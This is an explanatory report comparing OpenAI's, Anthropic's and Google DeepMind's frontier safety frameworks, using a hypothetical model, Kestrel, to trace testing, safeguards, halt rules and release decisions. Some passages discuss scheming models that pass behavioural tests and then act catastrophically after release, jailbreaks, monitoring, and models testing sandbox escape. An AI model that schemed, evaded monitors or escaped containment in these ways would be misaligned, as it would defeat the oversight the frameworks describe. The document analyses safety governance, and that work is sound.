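| Model autonomy | Takes single actions when someone explicitly asks for them | Low | Low |

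Kestrel's overall score before mitigations is High because of its CBRN grade. OpenAI has to tighten security and can't release the model yet, but it can continue development, which is allowed for scores up to High.

OpenAI then trains Kestrel to refuse dangerous requests and removes some hazardous material from its training data. It runs the CBRN tests again and finds that a beginner no longer gets useful help, though an expert can still save some time. The CBRN grade falls to Medium. All four categories are now at Medium or below, so OpenAI can release Kestrel.

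If the CBRN grade had stayed at High after mitigations, OpenAI could not have released Kestrel but could have kept improving it. If the grade had still been Critical, OpenAI would have had to stop all development except safety work.

### Why OpenAI dropped it

When OpenAI replaced the scorecard in April 2025, it called re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It did not explain why, but the reason is probably that these tests detect only safeguards that change a model's answers.

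In 2023 OpenAI had suggested that limiting a model to trusted users might be enough to bring it back to Medium. But restricting who can use a model doesn't change its answers to test questions. If OpenAI offered Kestrel without any refusals to fifty vetted biology laboratories, it would still score High in the second round of tests, even though the risk would be much smaller. Monitoring that detects and bans suspicious customers also has no effect on a test score.

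The second grade could also make a model look safer than it was. A model that refused every test question would get a good grade, but that grade would become misleading once someone found a new jailbreak, a way of getting round the refusals. OpenAI planned to test the protected model under the worst conditions it knew of, but those tests could miss jailbreaks that users discovered later.

OpenAI's other reason was that it had not used Low and Medium. This fits the three rules, none of which treated a Low model differently from a Medium one. Models could be released only if they scored Medium or below, but a single threshold at High can set the same limit.

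The grades were still useful to people outside the company. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases whose Preparedness findings the company had published: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Four grades on a common scale let a reader without technical training compare models and notice when one was approaching High. Now OpenAI reports only whether a model has reached High or Critical, so a model just short of High has the same status as one far below it.

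Discussing persuasion, thezvi argued that the purpose of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI can still do this internally because its tests produce detailed results. The public no longer gets the scorecard's simple summary, although comparisons between old scorecards were never exact because OpenAI expected to revise both the tests and the definitions.

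OpenAI also dropped its firm promise of independent audits. It now works with outside evaluators if it decides that a launch warrants deeper testing and if a suitable evaluator is available.

In exchange, OpenAI promises to publish more about its safeguards, including a public account of them for any High model. Readers would have learned from the fall in Kestrel's CBRN grade from High to Medium that the protections worked, but little about how. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic calls version 2 "totally inadequate" overall but finds its structure more sensible than the old one, because OpenAI had thought more clearly about how tests and mitigations fit together. The critic also objects that OpenAI doesn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. That is a serious gap, because the scorecard at least had a fixed line for release, even though OpenAI had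 a poor method for deciding whether a model had crossed it.

### From automated tests to a system card

OpenAI describes the Capabilities Report as the new name for the scorecard, but the report covers only the model's abilities before safeguards. A separate Safeguards Report covers what the scorecard's post-mitigation grade was meant to measure.

The process begins when OpenAI plans a launch that could plausibly cross a threshold and whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. This includes every frontier model intended for release outside the company, and any system that can act on its own and substantially extend what AI can do, even if only employees will use it. An older model can need new reports if OpenAI changes the terms of access, such as by publishing its weights.

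Version 2 has no equivalent of the old rule about doubling effective compute, and it mostly requires tests before deployment. OpenAI can choose to test a model during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI is now strengthening its monitoring throughout development and adding safeguards earlier, so the pending rewrite may move some of these tests earlier too.

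Every covered model first goes through scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that use proxy tasks to approximate a dangerous ability. In biology, for example, OpenAI tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work and whether it can use tools to order materials online.

Each test has an indicative threshold, a level of performance that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. A model that crosses the threshold doesn't automatically get that rating, since OpenAI also considers how reliable the test was and any other evidence.

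OpenAI tries to measure what a capable attacker could get out of a model. It tests with the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses a test question on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it should also fine-tune the model, because outsiders could do so. It treats the result as a lower bound, since people may find better techniques after release.

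Staff compile the results in the Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence through a "deep dive", which can include expert attempts to misuse the model, tests by an outside organisation or a laboratory study with human participants. Deep dives are optional for any single launch.

If the model has reached High or Critical, OpenAI needs a Safeguards Report with four kinds of information:

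1. The ways in which this deployment could lead to severe harm, with the safeguards and security controls that address each one.
2. Evidence of how well those safeguards work.
3. An assessment of the risk that remains.
4. Any notable limitations in the information.

OpenAI can begin work on safeguards before it formally decides that a model has crossed a threshold. It expects most launches to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those built for earlier models. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

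The public doesn't automatically see either report. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each Tracked Category, the reasoning behind its decision and any other decisive facts. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI also publishes information about the safeguards. This material usually appears in a system card, a document released with the model.

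OpenAI may shorten or redact what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property. It has not promised to publish its indicative thresholds or to disclose when it has redacted something. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) relates its practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

OpenAI can also publish findings outside a system card. For example, it announced Astra's Critical rating in a post that also discussed the model's safeguards.

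### Kestrel under version 2

Suppose OpenAI launches Kestrel under the current rules. The model crosses the indicative thresholds in biology but not in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Because the biology tests are only proxies, the Safety Advisory Group asks for a deep dive.

In a small laboratory study, 12 of 20 novices who use Kestrel complete a difficult step, compared with 4 of 20 who have only tools available in 2021. The High threshold requires "meaningful" help, which OpenAI doesn't define with a number, so the group has to judge whether a threefold improvement among 40 people is enough. It decides that it is, so Kestrel counts as High in biology.

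The Safeguards Report sets out three ways someone could exploit this. A novice could ask for help in the ordinary chat product, a banned user could return with a new account, and a thief could steal the weights. OpenAI has trained Kestrel to refuse the novice's requests and added a system that blocks dangerous answers, and it reports how many hours experts needed to get past these safeguards. It checks identities to keep out banned users, and reports how many accounts its testers opened without detection. For theft, it describes its security controls and the results of outside audits. The report also discloses, as a limitation, that the testers had two weeks and a determined attacker could take longer.

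The Safety Advisory Group recommends release and the leadership agrees. Kestrel is still rated High when customers get access, whereas in 2024 OpenAI would have released it as a Medium model. Its abilities are the same in both cases, and its safeguards may be too.

Kestrel's system card rates the model High in biology and below High in the other two Tracked Categories. The card no longer includes a grade that would show Kestrel is better at helping with cyberattacks than at acting on its own, and it has no persuasion grade.

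If OpenAI wants to offer a version of a model without refusals to fifty vetted laboratories, it can argue in a Safeguards Report that these customers are trustworthy, citing evidence about how it checks them. The old test could not take such evidence into account.

### When each company writes, and for whom

The table compares these documents with their counterparts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

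| Document | What triggers it | How often it appears | Who reads the full version | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Scorecard (2023) | Any non-trivial change in a model's abilities | Frequent updates, with a monthly internal report | Safety Advisory Group, leadership and board | Findings published with frontier releases |
| OpenAI, Capabilities and Safeguards Reports (2025) | A launch that could plausibly cross a threshold and isn't already covered | Before each such launch | Safety Advisory Group; employees can request a summary | Results and reasoning for major releases, plus safeguards above High |
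| Anthropic, Capability and Safeguards Reports (RSP 2) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Whenever either limit is reached | Decision-makers, with comments from internal critics and outside experts | Overviews on a public page |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports (RSP 3.4) | A fixed schedule, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Every three to six months | Top executives, board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees | The report with some redactions |
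| Google DeepMind, safety case | A model reaches a CCL and the company plans a covered deployment | Once per case, with later updates | An internal governance body | Model cards for Gemini releases |

### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic introduced its Capability and Safeguards Reports in October 2024. Six months later, OpenAI adopted its own pair of reports and acknowledged that they were similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic hoped that bringing all the evidence together would give its decision-makers a fuller picture of the risk and make it easier for others to comment.

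When Anthropic introduced the reports, it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. OpenAI, by contrast, chose automated tests with preset thresholds in 2025.

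Anthropic's approach puts more of the burden of proof on the company. If Kestrel's biology results were ambiguous, Anthropic would struggle to argue that the model was clearly below the threshold. Given the same results, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would decide whether to investigate further.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Risk Reports have covered its publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated AI research than the models in earlier reports. The reports always include models that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

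Risk Reports also cover more than OpenAI's reports do. OpenAI assesses whether the safeguards for one launch reduce the risk enough. Anthropic assesses the remaining risk from each threat and from its models as a whole, then explains why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It also has to review its recent conduct, including departures from the safeguards it described last time, safety goals it missed, and decisions to use powerful models internally between reports, so readers can check each report against the previous one.

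This schedule can leave gaps. A report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published a report on March 1 that covered its models up to January 30, and it released Kestrel on February 10, the next report might not appear until September 1, nearly seven months after the release.

If Kestrel is significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases Kestrel. For comparable internal models, it has 30 days from when it recognises the risk. Anthropic makes both judgments itself, so it can wait until the next report to cover a model it considers only slightly better.

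Anthropic has narrowed access to its unredacted Risk Reports. In version 3.0 of its policy, it promised them to all employees with regular security clearance. In July 2026 it reduced this to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information, and promised other staff with regular clearance a minimally redacted version.

The same update required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version, and Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each. Two hundred informed employees are still a useful check, because they can object if the public version is misleading. At OpenAI, employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but the company can withhold highly sensitive details.

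### External review of Risk Reports

Anthropic wants outside experts to review its Risk Reports and publish what they think. Reviewers receive a version with only legally necessary redactions. They assess the quality of the evidence and the reasoning, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether Anthropic was right to keep parts of the report secret. They are free to criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

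Reviewers must have experience with evaluations, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there. Organisations that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income shouldn't be chosen either. Since July 2026, several reviewers have been allowed to divide a report, as long as at least one of them sees each part.

A review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one or if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A review requested by the trust may be private. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has declared met, according to Zinner. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the trust or the Responsible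 Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

The review may also come too late to influence the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. This is still a stronger commitment than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may seek independent opinions but doesn't have to, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them.

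### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against its CCLs before the first external release. It may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the risk. For later versions, it checks whether the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion and repeats the full assessment only if it has.

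Google DeepMind's automated tests have "alert thresholds", which resemble OpenAI's indicative thresholds but are meant to be crossed earlier. A model that crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds may already have reached High or Critical, while a model that crosses one of Google DeepMind's might reach a CCL before the next assessment.

If Kestrel triggered an alert, Google DeepMind would analyse how close the model was to the CCL and write a response plan. If it judged that the model was still far from the CCL and the risk was acceptable, it could also raise the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, but it allows the company to respond to a warning by raising the threshold that triggered it.

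When a model reaches a CCL, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case. The 2025 version of its framework listed the factors that a safety case for misuse could consider: how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what happens if someone disables the protections. The factors also include tests of how often the protected model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks. These tests are the closest current equivalent to OpenAI's old post-mitigation grade, but they are only one part of the safety case.

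A governance body inside the company reviews the safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in February of that year that general release requires this body's approval and that the company keeps updating the safety case afterwards. In September, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain CCLs. The current framework requires internal deployments to be reviewed only if they are "high-risk" and the model reaches a CCL for AI research or the lower threshold for misalignment. Of these, only deployments of models that reach a CCL for AI research need a safety case. Google DeepMind would therefore need a safety case for Kestrel's biology skills before releasing the model to the public, but not before its own staff used it.

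## Safeguards required once a threshold is crossed

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists what OpenAI must do when a model reaches the High or Critical threshold. These duties depend on the category.

| Category | Duties at High | Duties at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards; support better pandemic preparedness |
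| Cybersecurity | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use; support better cyberdefence | Halt development on the same terms |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls only | Halt development on the same terms |

The self-improvement row has the lightest requirements. Suppose a hypothetical model, Kestrel, were as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a mid-career engineer, but below High in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI would have to guard Kestrel's weights, but it could release the model without extra misuse protections and let its staff use it throughout the company. If Kestrel could carry out long tasks without direction, OpenAI might also require a Safeguards Report on misalignment, but the company lists this only as a "potential response".

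*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively suggests that internal use of a model that does much of a laboratory's research should trigger misalignment safeguards. That would make sense, because such a model may also write the code that trains and tests its successors.

### The halt rule

Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the protections, even if it hasn't built them. But OpenAI elsewhere requires working safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model, so it must have them in place before it continues. A model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical also needs extra protection during development, but it doesn't trigger the halt.

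OpenAI left important details unspecified. All its examples of safeguards are for the High threshold, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It declared Astra Critical in September 2026 without having published that update. It also didn't define "further development". In 2023, OpenAI explicitly allowed safety work to continue on a model it had to stop developing, but the current rule has no such exception. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could start training a new model with the same methods while development of the first is halted.

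### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

Before OpenAI releases a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each safeguard in a Safeguards Report, OpenAI staff decide how to measure it and how well it must perform, a level OpenAI calls an efficacy threshold. OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" with a number or a fixed set of protections.

Once a threshold is crossed, OpenAI has to support at least one claim about each route to harm. It lists three possible claims about malicious users and five about misaligned models.

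| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | Evidence it might use |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users can't get dangerous help, even with jailbreaks | The effort experts need to break the protections; results of public jailbreak bounties |
| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop abusers before the harm becomes unacceptable | Detection rates; the time it takes to fix a new jailbreak |
| Trust-based access | The people with access won't use it to cause severe harm | Gradual release to more users, with checks for abuse |
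| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out harmful tasks alone | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations | Attempts to provoke harmful behaviour; records of past deployments |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions that rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| System oversight | People and AI monitors catch harmful actions in time | Tests with a deliberately hostile agent |
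| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to do harm | Tests of whether it can escape from weaker containment |

OpenAI describes its examples of safeguards and tests as illustrative, so it can use others. This lets it match the safeguards to the launch.

It is hard to decide how much protection is enough. Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon from Kestrel. Refusals stop 950 of them and monitors stop another 40 before they can do any harm, so ten still get what they wanted. OpenAI's published test doesn't settle whether ten is few enough. The efficacy thresholds should settle it, but OpenAI sets them internally and hasn't promised to publish them.

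In April 2025 OpenAI said its revised Preparedness Framework set "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing risk. But a critic points out that "sufficiently minimizing" risk is a correct requirement for a model at any level of danger, so it doesn't specify what the High threshold requires.

The critic's objection to the misalignment claims is more serious. OpenAI could support a claim of value alignment with behavioural tests, or even with records of how earlier models behaved. But a scheming model, one that hides its aims from its developers, could behave well in every test and take a catastrophic action only rarely, after release. Behavioural tests can't provide strong evidence against this possibility.

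OpenAI has since accepted part of this argument. In November 2026 it wrote that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. Using several layers of protection is better than resting a safety argument on a single claim, but it can take substantial computing power. Constantin reported an overhead of about 20 percent for OpenAI's new monitoring. OpenAI still asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access, but it has no public measure of sufficiency.

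According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also wants companies across the industry to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a shared capability limit. For the first limit, it suggests criteria based on whether people can monitor the models, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits.

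OpenAI's security requirements for High models are more specific than its misuse requirements. They include strong multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and regular outside audits. But OpenAI doesn't identify the attackers these measures must stop, so outsiders can't tell whether they are meant to keep out a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

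### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers deployment and security. Since October 2024, Anthropic has allowed the deployment safeguards to vary with the audience. A model open to the general public has to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which experts try to get past its protections. For its own staff and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic can combine access controls with monitoring.

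Anthropic's security standard excludes some attackers. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025, it explained that its main concern about weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the protections on almost any request, than from theft. It also reasoned that few employees would be able to steal a model. Readers may not find this convincing, but they can see which risk Anthropic has accepted, whereas OpenAI's list of controls doesn't show which risks OpenAI has accepted.

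ASL-3 also lets Anthropic change the details of its safeguards. In 2024 the company replaced many specific measures with descriptions of what the safeguards must achieve. But in RSP 3.4, it promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. These protections include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges, which must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used for this purpose. OpenAI has no similar rule that safeguards for the next High model must be as strong as those for the last one.

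The standard seems to have changed what Anthropic did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. He says researchers made the classifiers a priority largely because of it, and that it persuaded departments with other priorities to help. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the work on version 3, though he writes in a personal capacity.

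Karnofsky thinks the effect on security was mixed. Anthropic worked hard to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which makes large files such as the weights harder to steal. He thinks this was a reasonable choice, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it more broadly. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop skilled employees who were authorised to access the weights. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably could have met even without the data limits.

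### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, created a five-level scale for the security of model weights. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a system could probably keep out:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy opportunities.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations.
5. The most capable of those organisations when the theft is a top priority.

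RAND judged that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Even level 4 is very demanding, because it requires resisting professional spies with large budgets.

Google DeepMind used this scale when it added security levels to its framework in February 2025. It recommended level 2 for models that reached its misuse thresholds, level 3 for models that substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it, because it judged that theft of a model in the last group would do the most lasting damage. Version 3.1 also has a "Security Level 2+" standard, which the GovAI post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts among the main improvements.

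Outsiders can learn more from a security level than from OpenAI's list of practices because they can ask whether a company could keep out a particular kind of attacker. But Google DeepMind only recommends its levels. Under version 3.1 of its framework, it can proceed with a lower level if it judges its security "adequate", for instance because that security matches the protection of similar models. It can also publish the weights if it decides the benefits outweigh the risks.

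Google DeepMind's test for deployment resembles OpenAI's. Safeguards must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable level", in proportion to the harm the model could cause, "thus balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI's definition of sufficient safeguards doesn't include the value of innovation.

OpenAI's duties at its Critical threshold begin during development, whereas Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release, even if a model is far above the Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind makes adequate security a condition of further development, but its rules for accepting risk don't require a halt if security is inadequate.

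### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the strictest promise of the three companies. Version 2.2 of its RSP described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that version 3 removed this language.

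Anthropic also split the safeguards for each threshold into those it plans to carry out whatever its competitors do and those it recommends to the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
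| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply ASL-3-strength safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe its models, monitoring and overall risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
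| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security, logging, alignment and red-teaming projects | Protection against state-backed teams, company insiders and the models themselves, with security near RAND level 4 |

For automated research, Anthropic recommends that companies make it impossible for any insider, including the chief executive, to use the models for catastrophic ends. It doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own. So when it declared the automated research threshold met in November 2026, as Zinner reported, it had to follow its own plan but did not have to reach level 4.

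Anthropic still promises to delay development in certain situations, depending on how far ahead its competitors are and how careful they are being. Version 3 also drops a threshold that would have applied earlier. In 2025, a model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher would have required an "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

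### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to explore unconventional security projects that might protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers. Another is to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

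Anthropic says the targets in its Roadmaps are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It promises to grade its progress publicly and keep old Roadmaps online, so readers can see if it removes a goal. It can change the goals, although it will "strive to avoid" making them easier just because it couldn't meet them.

Karnofsky defends the Roadmap by arguing that people work hardest towards goals that are difficult but possible. He says a runner finishes a race faster by trying for a personal best than for a world record. When choosing goals, Anthropic asked the staff who would do the work whether it was feasible. He concedes that the policy doesn't force a company to write a good Roadmap, but he hopes that outsiders will compare companies' Roadmaps and criticise the weak ones.

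### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's official reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In February 2026 it wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

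Karnofsky adds that the old promise had become impossible to keep without badly damaging the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company so severely that the effect would be similar.

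He also thinks the promise gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have severely damaged the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

A unilateral pause could also fail to persuade anyone else. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that its models are safe but can't show that they're dangerous either. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much more research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects most people would have thought Anthropic was raising a false alarm if it had stopped all development on that evidence.

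### Objections to the change

Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, think dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a visible breach, followed by public criticism and perhaps government intervention. Disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report and justifying the release won't provoke the same reaction.

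They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, could cite the change as a reason to weaken their own promises without adopting the Risk Reports and Roadmap that are meant to compensate. Anthropic has already lost some people's trust because it let many believe the pause was unconditional, even though it could always revise the policy and had included an exception for reckless competitors.

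Anthropic believes companies can't solve the problem individually, which also implies that it should campaign harder for regulation. Williams and Freund think it isn't doing enough. They suggest promises Anthropic could keep whatever its competitors do, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the Roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

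They nevertheless became more positive about version 3 after studying it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception while claiming that the added risk was small, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option. The comparison is fair if Anthropic would never have paused. Karnofsky doesn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly because of such a policy.

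His point about pressure is the best argument for the change. If nothing happens when Anthropic declares a threshold crossed, it has less reason to hide the crossing, but the declaration also does less to protect anyone. Companies can still slow down without having promised to, but they also decide when to resume. In late 2026, according to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents.

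### Which promises bind

The companies' choice of verbs shows how much freedom they have left themselves.

| Company and subject | Operative words | How far the promise binds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release at High | "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk | Firm on timing, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
| OpenAI, Critical | "halt further development" | Firm, but ends when OpenAI has specified a standard that it writes itself |
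| OpenAI, examples of safeguards | "could consider" | Not binding |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | "will maintain or improve" | Firm, with existing protections as the minimum |
| Anthropic, industry recommendations | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Not binding unless its promises about competitors apply |
| Anthropic, Roadmap | "will" publish; "strive to avoid" weaker goals | Binding on publication, but not on results |
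| Google DeepMind, security | "recommended security level", or "adequate" security | Weak, because its own judgment can replace the level |
| Google DeepMind, choice of safeguards | "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached" | Binding on the process more than on the safeguards |

Language that sounds binding can be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's plan for automated research begins "We will" and lists several demanding projects, but according to a footnote, the plan only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and the Roadmap's goals are explicitly not commitments. Similarly, OpenAI's order to halt at Critical appears in a column headed "safeguard guidelines", although OpenAI separately requires safeguards for Critical models in mandatory language.

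Promises bind a company most when an outsider could catch it breaking them. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a Roadmap, and its own staff can tell whether its classifiers have become weaker. OpenAI's halt rule would be nearly as strong if OpenAI had published a Critical standard. Claims that safeguards are "sufficient" or "acceptable" are much harder to contest, because only the company knows the standard it applies.

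### A flexible standard or a fixed one

The strongest case for flexibility is that a company can't know years in advance which safeguards will work. Karnofsky argues that a bad commitment can take up the time of the people who care most about safety and encourage everyone else to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose. Anthropic's work on data limits shows how a reasonable requirement can divert effort from more useful work. OpenAI's approach also lets it protect a model for vetted biologists differently from a public chatbot. A uniform standard might block useful research or leave the chatbot underprotected.

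A fixed standard is most valuable when a company has a finished model and wants to release it. Every week of delay is expensive, so the people judging the safeguards have a reason to approve them. If the company has already stated the required protection, it has to meet that standard or change it publicly. Anthropic's classifiers are good evidence that this works, since Karnofsky credits the RSP with driving progress that he thinks the company wouldn't have made otherwise.

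Fixed standards therefore make the most sense for dangers that companies already know how to guard against, such as novices seeking help with known biological weapons. A detailed list of required controls makes less sense for superhuman AI researchers, because nobody has yet shown which controls would be enough. OpenAI could make its standard much firmer without giving up its flexibility. It already sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so it could publish those thresholds before testing begins, withholding any details that would help an attacker, and state which attackers its security is designed to stop.

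## Who decides whether a model is released

None of the three frameworks requires outside approval for a release, so each company makes the decision itself. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides unless the board intervenes. Anthropic requires two people to agree. Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal councils and says little about how they work.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports. It sends its recommendations, with reasons, to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. OpenAI Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

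OpenAI places no limit on whom the chief executive can designate, so the designee could be the head of safety or an executive whose main job is launching products.

The SAG settles some questions itself. OpenAI bases its thresholds on threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and the SAG approves these models. It also decides whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. For example, if a product team thinks an update is too minor to need testing, the SAG can rule that the framework covers it.

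The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, which OpenAI says preserves experience while leaving room for fresh perspectives. It also lets the chief executive drop a member who keeps objecting to launches at the end of the year, without having to dismiss them. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. If six of seven members opposed a release and the chair supported it, the group could still officially recommend going ahead.

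Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI says that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Some rule of this kind makes sense, because otherwise the group could block a launch by never finishing its review. But OpenAI attached no conditions, such as a deadline for the group's advice after which the chief executive could act, so in principle the chief executive could decide before the group had met. Doing this routinely would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, which treats the group's review as a normal step before launch.

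The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework, and Leadership decides whether to adopt them. The person the rules are meant to restrain can therefore rewrite them, but the board can reverse the change. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. It announced a rewrite 16 months after version 2 appeared, though it may have reviewed the framework in between without changing it.

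### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, its leaders included the directors Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

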